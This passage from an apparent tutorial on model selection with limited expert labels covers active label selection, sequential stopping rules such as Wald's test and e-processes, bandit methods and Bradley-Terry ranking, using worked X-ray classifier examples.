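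Two simple checks would have caught the failure on CoLA. One is to look for models that give the same answer to every input, which requires no labels. The other is to label ten random examples, which would almost certainly have shown that the model picked after 50 labels was better than the one picked after 100, because the gap between them was more than 55 points. A team using CODA should probably keep a small random sample to guard against very large losses, though it can't detect small ones.

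### When most of the candidates share a mistake

Shared mistakes usually make choosing easier, but they become a problem for consensus methods when most candidates make them and the best one does not.

Suppose a team has ten candidates, A and nine near-copies of B. The consensus then matches B's answers almost 100% of the time and A's only 85%, so A starts in last place even though it is the better classifier. A's correct answers on the disputed X-rays count as mistakes until an expert labels enough of those X-rays.

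Real collections contain many such families. In 16 of Kay and colleagues' 26 tasks, the candidates were snapshots from successive stages of a few training runs. The team choosing a model could give each family a single vote when forming the consensus. It could also start from equal probabilities, as Model Selector does, although Model Selector still uses the consensus to set ε.

### Comparing written answers

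Two written answers are rarely identical, so counting disagreements doesn't work for language models that reply in free text. Select-LLM, from Durmazkeser and colleagues, replaces agreement with a similarity score between 0 and 1, based for instance on shared words or on closeness of meaning. For each question q, it calculates

Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ Pₖ s(j, k),

where Pⱼ is the current probability that candidate j is best and s(j, k) is the similarity of the replies from j and k. It then asks the expert to answer the question with the lowest total. If the score is simply 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones, the total is the chance that two candidates drawn at random, according to their probabilities of being best, give the same answer.

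Suppose A has a 50% chance of being best, B 40% and C 10%. On one question, A and B give similar replies (similarity 0.9) and C's differs from both (0.2), for a total of 0.82. On another, B and C give similar replies (0.9) and A's differs from both (0.3), for a total of 0.64. Select-LLM picks the second question, which has the lower total because A and B, the two leading candidates, reply differently.

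Once the expert has written a reference answer, the method multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(s/τ), where s is now the similarity between the candidate's reply and the reference. τ serves the same purpose as ε. With τ at 1, a candidate whose reply scores 0.9 gains a factor of about 1.35 in probability relative to one whose reply scores 0.6. Durmazkeser and colleagues set τ much as Model Selector sets ε, using the average similarity between candidates' replies in place of expert answers, so τ also depends on the consensus.

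In tests on 23 datasets with 156 models, Select-LLM used 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest rival method to reach the point where it always found the best model. The smallest saving was on Russian-to-English translation, and the largest was on news summaries scored by word overlap.

The results are less favourable for small budgets. On six datasets, a simple rule that labels the questions with the least agreement was ahead for up to the first 16% of the budget. The budget ran up to the size of the pool, so in a pool of 500 questions the rule could be ahead for the first 80 labels, which may be all that a team can collect.

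Select-LLM's early mistakes can also be large. On a set of school maths problems, Durmazkeser and colleagues looked at the budget where it found the best model in 70% of runs. In the worst 5% of runs, its pick scored at least 14.4% below the best model, compared with 2.0% to 2.6% for random sampling and the other rivals. On a broad test of expert knowledge, the gap was 9.8% for Select-LLM and about 4% for the rivals. A team that cares more about keeping this gap small than about finding the best model might therefore be better off with random sampling at these budgets.

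### Labelling while the models are in use

All these methods assume that the team can search a pool for the best example to label. If requests arrive one at a time, the team has to decide whether to label each one before seeing the next. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, Online LLM Picker. The probability that it selects a request for labelling rises with two quantities.

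The method uses two quantities to decide whether to ask for a label. The first is how much the candidates' replies differ. The method treats each reply in turn as the correct answer, scores the others against it, and takes the largest variance among those scores. The second is the entropy of the candidates' probabilities of being best, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If all the candidates give the same reply, the method never asks for a label. Otherwise, the chance of asking is the product of the two quantities, with a minimum that declines over time.

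As in active testing, requests with a low chance of being labelled get larger weights, and the minimum chance limits how large those weights can become.

Turrin and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with more than 130 models. It needed up to 71.7% fewer labels than the best rival method to find the best model every time. The savings were less consistent when any model within 2.5% of the best was acceptable. The method then saved labels on five datasets, saved none on three, and needed 20% and 28% more on the other two. On grammar correction, the saving was under 1% at every margin tested.

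The paper recommends the method for data that change over time, but its streams were random draws from fixed test sets, so older requests were always as relevant as newer ones. The method adds up all past scores, so it might react slowly if the best model changed.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies changing conditions. For each new batch of images, its system, PORTAL, decides whether to keep a deployed image classifier as it is or switch to an adjusted version. PORTAL groups images by all the versions' predictions and estimates how common each true class is within a group, so a single label updates every comparison between versions. It also merges versions whose predictions are identical.

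In one test, an adjustment that usually helped became harmful when images of the same class arrived together. Accuracy was 22.6% with the adjustment and 50.9% without it. PORTAL reached 51.3%, so nearly all of its benefit came from not applying the adjustment. In another test, a second adjustment lost 5.8 points when it was always used, but gained 1.8 points on the unlabelled images when it was used only for batches where it did better on three labelled images. This took about 2,400 labels over 816 batches, because the team had to choose again for every batch.

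PORTAL's method of selecting images needed only slightly fewer labels than choosing among images on which the model versions disagreed. With four versions and the same stopping rule, it used 86 labels on average, compared with 97 for the disagreement method and 133 for random sampling, and accuracy was almost equal. Zhang and colleagues also compared two strong versions on brightened and compressed images, where 75 random labels still left a 24% to 39% chance of picking the worse one.

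In a simulation where the right answers changed suddenly but the predictions did not, old labels became harmful. A version of the system that kept all its past evidence collected no new labels, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Multiplying the weight of past labels by 0.9 after each batch brought accuracy back up to 68%. A team that selects models continuously should therefore keep collecting some labels even when the choice looks settled.

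### When extra labels make a wrong choice more certain

A random sample of the examples on which the candidates disagree fairly represents how often each candidate wins, but a sample of the most informative ones may not. Zhang and colleagues show that if the chosen examples favour the worse candidate by more than its true deficit, each additional label raises expected regret.

For example, portable X-ray machines produce two thirds of the disagreements, and A wins 80% of those. Fixed machines produce the other third, and A wins only 40% of those, so it wins two thirds overall. But if the selection rule picks only fixed-machine disagreements, perhaps because both classifiers are more confident there, the team chooses B about 84% of the time with 23 labels and 95% of the time with 65.

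Model Selector and Select-LLM can have this problem because they count every labelled example equally, regardless of how they chose it. PORTAL weights each group by its share of the data, which helps if the groups separate the two kinds of image. But its groups depend only on the predictions, so one group could still contain both fixed and portable images. A simple precaution is to draw part of the disagreement sample at random and check that the same candidate does best on that part.

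### How to read the reported savings

The most prominently reported savings are mostly the largest ones. Okanovic and colleagues report that Model Selector needed up to 94% fewer labels than the best rival to find the best candidate. To find a candidate within one point of the best, the median saving across their 18 collections of models was about 43%, and Model Selector needed more labels than the rival on three collections. To find one within five points, it needed more on 11 of the 18. This comparison is demanding because the rival is whichever method turned out best on each collection, which a team could not have known in advance.

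These savings also depend on a very strict standard, because the researchers count the labels a method needs to succeed in every repeated run, often out of 1,000. Random sampling does especially badly by this standard when two candidates differ on only a handful of examples, because it may have to label almost the whole pool to find them all. A team that would accept a 5% chance of a wrong pick could see a quite different saving. The percentages also don't show how many labels are still needed. An 80% saving on 900 labels leaves 180.

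Another difficulty is that these studies define the best candidate by its score on the pool itself. That is the right target if the chosen model will only process the rest of the pool, as in the use Okanovic and colleagues describe. But a hospital will use the model on future patients, and its pool is only a sample of them.

Suppose two candidates are one point apart, d is 5% and the pool holds 1,000 X-rays. In about 8% of such pools, the worse candidate scores higher by chance. A method that always picks the higher scorer on the pool would then choose the wrong model for future patients, even if the expert labelled all 50 or so disagreements. Only a larger pool reduces this risk, and one is easy to assemble when unlabelled examples are plentiful.

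None of these methods comes with a guarantee that applies to a real audit. The theory behind Model Selector shows that its greedy choices are close to optimal if a single error rate describes how the labels arise, but the method's tuned values of ε suggest that one rate does not. Durmazkeser and colleagues leave both guarantees and stopping rules for Select-LLM to future work. PORTAL can stop by itself when the labels left in its budget could not change its choice, whatever they turned out to be, but that choice may still be wrong. By contrast, a team that labels, in random order, the examples on which A and B disagree can calculate its chance of a wrong pick for any gap it assumes.

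## Deciding when to stop labelling

Suppose a team plans to label 23 disagreements between A and B, and A wins nine of the first ten. The other 13 labels are very unlikely to change the choice. If the final score is 12–11 instead, the team has to choose on a margin of one win. With a stopping rule, the team uses the results so far to decide whether to keep labelling, so harder choices get more labels. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow for this, because they assume a number of labels fixed in advance.

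### Why repeated checks raise the error rate

Suppose A and B are equally good, so each is equally likely to win any disagreement, and the team tests at the 5% level whether A is better. With 23 disagreements, an ordinary test requires A to win at least 16, which happens by luck 4.7% of the time.

Suppose the team calculates the p-value after every label and stops as soon as it falls below 5%. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to A if the two models are equally good. The team can first stop after five labels, if A has won all five. For equally good models, the probability of this is 1/32, or 3.1%. The next chance to stop comes after eight labels, when seven wins are enough. A can win exactly seven of eight in eight different orders, but three of these begin with five wins, so the team would already have stopped. The other five orders add 5/256, or 2.0%. The chance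 of a false alarm is therefore 5.1% by the eighth label, which is above the 5% limit, and 11.3% by the 23rd. With unlimited labelling, a false alarm would be certain.

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated trials of a reading app that had no effect, checking the results after every ten pupils in each group. By the tenth check, 19.5% of the trials had wrongly shown an effect, and by the hundredth, 37.6% had. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, repeatedly checked an ordinary 95% interval for two equally good systems. One wrongly came out ahead of the other in 16.4% of simulations, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check.

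These false alarms don't reduce accuracy, because either choice is right when two models are equally good. They matter only to a team that needs proof that one model is better. A team that just has to pick a model can use a simpler rule.

### Stopping at a five-win lead

The simpler rule comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test compares how probable the results so far are under two hypotheses. Here, one hypothesis is that A wins two thirds of the disagreements, and the other is that B does. A win for A is twice as likely under the first hypothesis (2/3 against 1/3), so it doubles the ratio of the two probabilities, and a win for B halves it. When A is five wins ahead, the ratio is 2⁵, or 32 to 1, however many labels it took. Stopping at 32 to 1 in either direction therefore means stopping when either model is five wins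 ahead.

If A has a two-thirds chance of winning each disagreement, the chance of picking B is 1/33, or 3.0%. Swapping every win in a sequence of results that ends with B five ahead gives a sequence that ends with A five ahead and is 32 (2⁵) times as likely. A is therefore 32 times as likely as B to reach a five-win lead first.

The audit takes about 14 labels on average. A's final lead is +5 with probability 32/33 and −5 with probability 1/33, which averages 4.7. Each label adds an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to the lead, so the average number of labels is 4.7 × 3, or about 14. A fixed sample with the same error rate takes about 28 by the normal formula, or 29 by an exact count. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer labels on average, whichever hypothesis is true. However, about one in twelve audits runs past 28 labels.

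The team can choose a different lead. The table assumes that exactly one model is right on 15% of examples.

| Lead needed to stop | Chance of a wrong pick if A wins two thirds | Average labels if A wins two thirds | Average labels if the models are equal | Largest expected regret at any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wins | 11.1% | 7 | 9 | 0.69 points |
| 4 wins | 5.9% | 11 | 16 | 0.52 points |
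| 5 wins | 3.0% | 14 | 25 | 0.42 points |
| 7 wins | 0.8% | 21 | 49 | 0.30 points |

The rule makes more mistakes when the models are closer than the team assumed. If A wins only 55% of the disagreements, the chance of picking B rises to about 27%, after an average of 23 labels. But the accuracy gap is then only 15% × (0.55 − 0.45), or 1.5 points, so the expected regret is 0.4 points. This is nearly the worst case for a five-win lead, whose expected regret peaks at 0.42 points when the gap is about 1.9 points (last column). A fixed sample of 23 disagreements has a higher peak, about 0.53 points, and usually requires more labels.

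These figures assume that the team labels disagreements in random order. If the hospital's expert started with the fixed-machine images, where B wins 60% of the disagreements, the rule would pick B about 88% of the time. Even with random order, an expert who is right on only 90% of the disagreements would double the error rate to about 6% and raise the average number of labels needed to 16.

Stopping early also exaggerates the gap. When A wins two thirds of the disagreements, 13% of audits end at 5–0, which makes the gap look like 15 points instead of five. The team can still trust its choice of model.

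### Checking at planned times

The five-win rule always produces a winner, even if the models are equal, so it cannot prove that one is better. Clinical trials have long used group sequential tests to show that one treatment is better than another. The investigators decide in advance when to look at the data and set a stricter threshold for each look, so that the total chance of finding a difference when there is none stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time, which for two looks is a p-value of about 0.029. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's version requires much stronger evidence at early looks. For this version, Patra and Jha give thresholds of about 0.005 halfway through and 0.048 at the end.

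A small version for A and B needs no special software. The team plans to check the results after 12 disagreements and again after 23. It declares A better at the first check if A has won at least 11, which has a 0.3% chance if the models are equal. Otherwise it continues to 23 and requires at least 16 wins in total, which has a 4.7% chance if the models are equal. The chance of wrongly declaring A better at either check is therefore at most 5.0%.

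This plan rarely saves labels, because a model that wins two thirds of the disagreements passes the first look only 5% of the time. If the team accepts ten wins at the first look, the chance of passing rises to 18%, but it must then require 17 wins at the end to keep the false-positive rate safely below 5%.

A team that planned when to check its results can still change the plan after seeing some of them. Suppose the plan requires A to win at least 16 of 23 disagreements, and A has won nine of the first 12. A needs seven of the remaining 11, which would happen 27.4% of the time if the models were equal. The team may replace the rest of the plan with any other test whose chance of a false alarm is at most 27.4%. For example, it could label 40 more disagreements instead of 11 and require 23 wins, which has a 21% chance if the models are equal. The overall error rate stays below 5% even though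 the team saw the first results before choosing the new test.

### Betting against equality

If the team wants to check the results whenever it likes, it can treat the audit as a series of bets. A bettor starts with one dollar and stakes a third of their current money on A winning each disagreement. Their money is multiplied by 4/3 if A wins and by 2/3 if B wins. If the models are equally good, these multipliers average to 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money, and if B is better, they should expect to lose it. A large gain is therefore evidence that A is better.

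The bettor's running total is an example of an e-process, and its guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If M starts at 1, never goes below zero and is not expected to rise at any step under the hypothesis being tested, then

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, the threshold is 20 dollars. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20 dollars. Their expected money on stopping is still at most one dollar, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore look as many times as it likes, without planning the looks in advance.

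At a score of 16–8, where the ordinary p-value was 7.6%, the bettor has $3.90. Reaching $20 takes at least 11 labels, if A wins them all, and about 55 on average if A wins two thirds. An ordinary test with 80% power also needs about 55, but the bettor reaches $20 by then in only about 60% of audits. Patra and Jha found a similar loss of power in their simulations. When the app raised scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, their e-process detected the effect in 48% of trials by 400 pupils per group and 92% by 1,000, while a test planned for 400 per group detected it in 81%. When there was no effect, the e-process had a false-alarm rate of only about 2%, partly because its guarantee must hold even for a trial that never ends.

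Bet size matters too. If A wins only 55% of the disagreements, a bettor who always stakes a third of their money on A will lose in the long run, even though A is better. Practical methods adjust the stake to past results, or average the winnings of several bettors who use different stakes. Both are valid as long as each bettor sets the stake before seeing the next label.

Wald's test and group sequential tests fit the same scheme. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that multiplying likelihood ratios and stopping at 1/α gives Wald's test without its lower limit. It also proves that flexible trial designs are formally equivalent to bets. In the plan with two looks, a score of 9–3 leaves a 27.4% chance of a false alarm. Dividing that chance by 5% gives the equivalent bettor's money at that point, about $5.50. The bettor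 then stakes it all on reaching 16 wins and ends with either $20 or nothing. Such designs use nearly all of the permitted error, which gives them more power, but a bettor who keeps some money back can continue if the result is inconclusive.

A confidence sequence turns the bets into a range for the gap. Instead of testing only whether the models are equal, the team tests every possible gap and keeps those that the bets have not yet ruled out. With the stated probability, the range contains the true gap at every sample size at once. For results between −1 and 1, Hait gives a simple version whose margin after n labels is

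√((n + ρ) log((n + ρ)/(ρα²)))/n,

where ρ sets the sample size at which the range is relatively tightest. With ρ = 20 and 100 disagreements, the margin on the average of D is 0.31, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary interval. Multiplying by the 15% discordance rate gives a margin on the accuracy gap of 4.6 points instead of 2.9.

### When the candidates are nearly equal

A test for a difference may never finish when two models are almost equal, so many procedures add a rule for this case. Under equivalence stopping, the team sets a margin in advance and stops labelling once the whole range of plausible values for the gap between the models lies within it. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the models are nearly equal, because the sample may be too small.

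Showing that two models are equivalent can take far more labels than choosing between them. Suppose A and B were exactly equal and the team wanted to show that they were within one point of each other. With a discordance rate of 15%, the team would have to show that A's share of the wins was between 46.7% and 53.3%. A test with a fixed sample size and 80% power would need about 1,900 disagreements. Showing only that A is no more than a point worse than B would still take about 1,400. The five-win rule would choose between them after 25 labels on average. It does not guarantee that the chosen model is within a point of the other, but its expected regret is at most 0.42 points, whatever the true gap between the models.

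Proving equivalence takes far fewer labels when the models are similar. At a discordance rate of 5%, the same one-point test needs about 210 disagreements. If two yes/no classifiers disagree on less than 1% of the target data, their accuracies cannot differ by more than a percentage point, so the team needs no expert labels.

Futility stopping means ending an audit early because it is unlikely to show what the team hoped. The simplest version carries no risk because the team stops only when success is impossible. If the plan requires A to win 16 of 23 disagreements, the team can stop as soon as B has won eight. Other versions stop when success is still possible but improbable, which saves more labels but misses some real differences.

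Arviv and colleagues combined several of these rules with Pocock's test. They used recorded answers from 206 models that handle images and text, on six of the 31 benchmarks in a leaderboard, with about 14,400 examples in total. They first checked the results after 600 examples, then after every further 100. Even the 80% reduction in labelling, for a margin of 2.5 points on a single score, leaves about 2,900 outputs to score for each model.

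They also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When the gap between two models was more than two points, stopping early usually reduced the number of examples needed by at least 60%. When it was under 1.2 points, the test typically used the full set without showing a significant difference. Overall, the test showed a significant difference for 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Much of that advantage presumably came from continuing far beyond 1,200 examples on the hard pairs.

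Two features limit how far these results apply to expert labels. A small language model did the scoring, and no stopping rule can remove its mistakes. The tests also control the error rate for each pair of models separately. With 1,000 pairs of equally good models, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false differences, so a ranking built from such tests needs a further correction.

### Testing many candidates separately

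With more than two candidates, the team may also be able to choose which one to test next. Researchers call this best-arm identification, because each candidate is like the arm of a slot machine with an unknown payout. The usual methods assume that each test scores one candidate on one example, as when an expert judges a written reply.

The difficulty depends on

H = Σ 1/Δᵢ²,

where Δᵢ is candidate i's gap to the best, and the best candidate counts with its gap to the runner-up. The number of tests needed for a given error rate is roughly proportional to H. For four candidates with accuracies of 90%, 89.7%, 85% and 70%, H is about 222,600, and the top two account for 99.8% of it. Without the 89.7% candidate, H falls to 825. If the team accepts any candidate within one point of the best, it can count gaps smaller than a point as one point, which brings H for all four down to about 20,400.

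A team can save judgements by dropping the weakest candidates early. Suppose it has eight candidates and can make 240 judgements, 80 in each of three rounds. In the first round, every candidate gets ten judgements and the worst four drop out. The remaining four get 20 each, and the last two get 40 each. Each finalist gets 70 judgements in total, compared with 30 under an equal split. However, ten judgements may be too few to keep the best candidate from being dropped in the first round.

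Upper-confidence sampling never permanently drops anyone. UCB-E, which Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck introduced in 2010, tests whichever candidate has the highest value of

average score + √(a/number of tests so far).

The second term gives a larger bonus to candidates with fewer tests. With a = 1, a candidate averaging 90% over 100 tests has a value of 1.00, and one averaging 85% over 25 tests has a value of 1.05, so the second gets the next test. A candidate averaging 60% over 25 tests has a value of 0.80 and ranks behind both. The method's weakness is that a is hard to set, because the theory allows a larger a when H is small, but H depends on the gaps the team is trying to discover.

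*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) improves on UCB-E by predicting the scores not yet collected. Its method, PULSE, describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers, and combines the two lists to estimate the chance of a right answer. It learns the questions' numbers from the results of older models. The predictions may be wrong, so PULSE compares them with each new real score and corrects the average, much as the control variates in active testing do.

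On two collections of questions, each with about 2,200 newer models to choose from, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worse than using no predictions, so the correction is essential.

PULSE reduces the number of model calls, not the number of human labels. In the experiments, every question already had a known answer, and each model began with its own random selection of 64 questions. With 2,200 models and a pool of 12,000 questions, this first round alone would cover nearly every question. If an expert had to supply the answers, they would need to label nearly the whole pool before PULSE first chose which model to test next.

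*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) bases the decision to stop on cost, as Chick and colleagues recommend. For each candidate, its method, GittinsEval, calculates how good a fully tested alternative would have to be to make further tests of that candidate not worth their cost. GittinsEval tests the candidate with the highest value, and stops when the candidate with the highest value has already answered every question.

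GittinsEval typically stopped after spending 1–10% of the cost of testing everything. For one task, with 122 combinations of models and settings and 1,000 school maths questions, that would be about 1,200 to 12,200 answers if every answer cost the same. Regret was often near zero by then. Xie and colleagues chose the setting that trades accuracy against cost after studying its effect on the same benchmarks. The method also does not guarantee a particular error rate on real data.

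### When one label scores every candidate

Much of this changes for classifiers, because a single label can score all of them. The team no longer has to split its labelling budget among candidates, so the sum H is the wrong measure of difficulty. The number of labels needed depends largely on the best model's closest rival, since the same labels also rule out weaker candidates.

In Hait's simulation of five systems, each example was run on all five, and the procedure identified the best system after a median of 9,380 examples. That took 46,900 model calls, but with one reference answer per example, an expert would supply only 9,380 labels. This is still a very large number for a gap of eight points, because the method is deliberately cautious and allows for ten pairs of systems in each of four groups of examples. It never picked the wrong system in 2,000 runs.

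Dropping losing candidates can still save labels, because the team no longer needs to label examples on which only a dropped candidate disagrees with the rest. With ten candidates, the team can extend the five-win rule by dropping any candidate that falls eight wins behind another on the examples where the two disagree. If the best candidate wins at least two thirds of its disagreements with each rival, the probability that a given rival eliminates it is at most about 1/256. With nine rivals, the total risk is at most about 3.5%.

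Eliminating one rival takes about 24 labels on average. The same labels would eliminate all nine rivals if they are near-copies of B, but the total could reach about 210 if each disagrees with A on different images. Both figures are below the 380 random labels it took to choose among ten candidates with a 5% error rate.

If the team needs proof that a candidate is the best, rather than just a choice, it can run a bet for every pair and drop a candidate when a rival's bettor reaches 180 dollars instead of 20. Only nine of these bets can wrongly eliminate the best candidate, each with a chance of at most 1/180, so the total chance of eliminating it is at most 5%. The higher threshold raises the average number of disagreements needed for the closest pair from about 55 to a little over 90.

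### What each rule guarantees

The sizes in this table are disagreements between A and B, except for the last two rows, where a method tests many models separately.

| Rule | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Practical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | At most a 5% chance of a wrong pick if the better model wins two thirds | Random order | 23 |
| Five-win lead | A 3% chance of a wrong pick in the same case | Random order | 14 on average, never fewer than 5 |
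| Group sequential test | At most a 5% chance of a false proof | Random order, looks planned in advance | 55 to 60 at most, for 80% power |
| E-process | At most a 5% chance of a false proof, whenever the team stops | Random order, each bet set before the next label | About 55 on average, with wide variation |
| UCB-E and PULSE | A calculable chance of finding the best model | A setting that depends on the unknown gaps | 64 answers per model before PULSE starts choosing |
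| GittinsEval | The best balance of score and cost under its own model, if it finishes testing the chosen candidate | Independent candidates and roughly normal errors | 1–10% of the cost of testing everything |

A team with a few dozen labels and two candidates should normally use the lead rule. A group sequential test suits a team that must justify its choice to others and can plan its labelling sessions. An e-process is better when the team cannot predict when the labels will arrive or when someone will ask for a decision.

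### One overall guarantee or one for each group

All these rules assume that the labelled examples have the same mix as the target data. Suppose the hospital's pool is 90% fixed-machine images, but half of the images in use will be portable. A would win only 47% of the disagreements in the pool, and the five-win rule would pick B about 63% of the time. To correct for this, the team can draw each disagreement at random from the portable images with probability two thirds, their share of the disagreements in the target data, and otherwise from the fixed-machine images. If the team can't control the draws, it can use importance weights and a confidence sequence that allows for them.

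Hait compared this pooled approach with a stratified one, which keeps a separate range for each group and then combines them. The data were two language models' answers to questions in 57 subjects, where one model led by about ten points. A single range for the overall gap showed which model was better after a median of 305 questions, while a separate guarantee for every subject took about 24,000 to 30,000.

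The second figure is high partly because Hait combined the ranges in a simple, conservative way, and better methods exist for a team that needs only the overall answer. But a team that wants to make a claim about each group can't avoid some of the extra labelling. In a simplified case with J equal groups, Hait calculates that separate guarantees need at least about J times as many labels.

The number of labelled examples needed also depends on the formula for the range. In a simulation with four groups and an overall gap of 7.3 points, a separate range for each group needed a median of 7,980 examples when the formula used only the limits of the scores, and 4,520 when it also estimated their variance. A single pooled range needed 965. An ordinary test planned in advance would need about 400 for 80% power.

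A team that is unsure of the future mix can list several plausible mixes and stop when the same model leads under all of them. This takes fewer labels than a guarantee for every group. For three mixes of the 57 subjects, Hait's best designs took a median of 285 questions, compared with about 200 for one mix under the same schedule of checks. These designs used information about the subjects that a real team would have to estimate, so the number of questions needed in practice would probably be somewhat higher.

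Comparing the models separately for each group is worth the extra labels when the better model differs between groups. For the hospital, applying the five-win rule to each type of machine takes about 28 labels on average, twice as many as making one overall choice. The rule picks A almost every time for portable machines and B about 88% of the time for fixed ones. Using A for portable images and B for fixed-machine images would be right on 91% of the new X-rays, one percentage point more than using A for everything.

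## Ranking models from head-to-head judgements

Suppose the hospital also wants a model to draft replies to patients' messages. There is no single correct reply, and a doctor may find it easier to say which of two drafts is better than to score either one. The audit label is then a preference between two outputs. Public arenas collect these labels from volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a draw.

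With two candidates, the formula for X-rays on which A and B disagree also applies to head-to-head comparisons. If the better model wins a share p of the decisive comparisons (those that aren't draws), its average lead per comparison, g, is 2p − 1. The table shows how many comparisons it takes to pick the better model 95% of the time.

| Win rate of the better model | Decisive comparisons | Judgements if half are draws |
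|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 30 |
| 60% | 65 | 130 |
| 55% | 270 | 540 |
| 52% | 1,690 | 3,380 |

Stopping early helps here too. If the better model wins 60% of decisive comparisons, a team that stops when either model is eight wins ahead needs 37 decisive comparisons on average and picks the worse model 3.8% of the time.

Draws increase the number of judgements needed because they don't show which model is better. In the toxicity test where Levtsov and Ustalov found 88% draws, getting 65 decisive comparisons would take about 540 judgements. Draws are rarer for written text, and rankings can stay fairly accurate despite a fair number of them. When Levtsov and Ustalov added artificial draws to a text-writing task, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with the reference order when half the comparisons were draws.

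### The Bradley-Terry model

With three or more candidates, the team needs a way to combine results from different pairs. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, it gives each candidate i a positive strength γᵢ and sets

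P(i beats j) = γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ).

A model with twice its rival's strength wins two thirds of the time. Only the ratios matter, so doubling every strength changes nothing.

If i beats j in wᵢⱼ comparisons, the likelihood of all the results is the product, over every ordered pair, of

[γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)]^wᵢⱼ.

The fitted strengths maximize this product. With these strengths, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

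Suppose doctors compare drafts from three models, X, Y and Z, 15 times per pair.

| Pair | Result | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 9–6 | 60% | 67% |
| Y against Z | 9–6 | 60% | 67% |
| X against Z | 13–2 | 87% | 80% |

X has 22 wins in total, Y has 15 and Z has 8. To fit the strengths by hand, start each at 1 and repeatedly replace it with

total wins ÷ Σ (comparisons with each rival ÷ sum of the two strengths).

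For X, the first step gives 22/(15/2 + 15/2) = 1.47. Y stays at 1 and Z falls to 0.53. The second step gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46, and the strengths settle in the ratio 4:2:1. With these strengths, X should win 10 of 15 against Y and 12 of 15 against Z, which matches its actual total of 22.

The fit puts X further above Y than their direct results do, because X did much better against Z than Y did. Pooling counts results against a shared opponent as indirect evidence, so a team can also compare X with Z when it has only compared each of them with Y.

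However, indirect evidence is weaker. A comparison that the favourite wins with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the information about the difference in log strength, and the standard error of that difference is one over the square root of the total information. An even match adds 0.25, but one that the favourite wins 90% of the time adds only 0.09. The variances also add along a chain of comparisons. The 30 comparisons involving Z therefore give only about as much information about X against Y as six more direct comparisons would. A team with two serious candidates should use its labels to compare those two directly.

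### How many comparisons a larger field needs

Pooling works only if a chain of comparisons links every candidate to every other. If doctors compare X only with Y, and Z only with a fourth model, there is no way to tell from their judgements whether X is better than Z. Small samples are also a problem, because a model that wins all of its comparisons gets an infinite estimated strength, even if there were only a few. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents that do data analysis, avoids this with a penalty that pulls extreme strengths back towards the rest.

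When m closely matched models all meet equally often, pooling the results makes the estimate for each pair as precise as m/2 times as many direct comparisons would. If the better model in a given pair wins 60% of the time, ordering that pair correctly 95% of the time then takes about 65 × (m − 1) decisive comparisons across all the models. For 12 models that is 715, compared with 4,290 if the team treated all 66 pairs separately. *DSArena* has 2,038 votes on 66 pairs, about 31 per pair. If the votes were evenly spread and the models close, pooling would make these as informative as about 185 direct votes per pair, enough to order two models with the same reliability when one wins 56% of the time.

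Levtsov and Ustalov looked for the number of comparisons at which rankings stop changing. They drew between 10 and 1,000 comparisons per pair of models and checked each ranking against one based on 100,000 per pair. They settled on 12 m log m comparisons per pair, where m is the number of models. For nine models, that is about 237 per pair, or 8,500 in all. They compared outputs automatically with known answers, so each comparison cost almost nothing.

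The multiplier of 12 is a demanding rule of thumb, chosen by trial. If there are no draws, 237 comparisons per pair among nine close models would separate two models when one beats the other only 52.5% of the time. A hospital that would accept either of two such models needs far fewer comparisons.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Comparing every pair equally often wastes labels on models that are out of contention. Suppose the best of ten models beats the runner-up 60% of the time and the other eight 75% of the time. Equal sampling would take nearly 700 comparisons to put the top two in the right order with 95% reliability. If the team already knew which model was best, it could check that model against each rival, with 95% reliability for each pair, using about 140 comparisons, 65 for the runner-up and nine for each of the others. Adaptive pairing tries to get close to 140 without knowing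 the best model beforehand.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) presents a method for finding the best model through head-to-head comparisons. A model can't be the best if even one rival beats it more than half the time, so for each weaker model, the method concentrates on the rival that can show this at the lowest cost. In the paper's three-model example, the first model beats the second 63% of the time and the third 65%, and the second beats the third 60%. The ideal split gives 57% of comparisons to the first and second models, 43% to the first and third, and none to the second and third. If the first model costs four times as much to run as either of the others, it is better to eliminate the third by comparing it with the second. On four sets of real arena votes, accounting for running costs cut total cost by only 2.4% to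 5.9%. The saving should be even smaller when most of the cost is a doctor's time.

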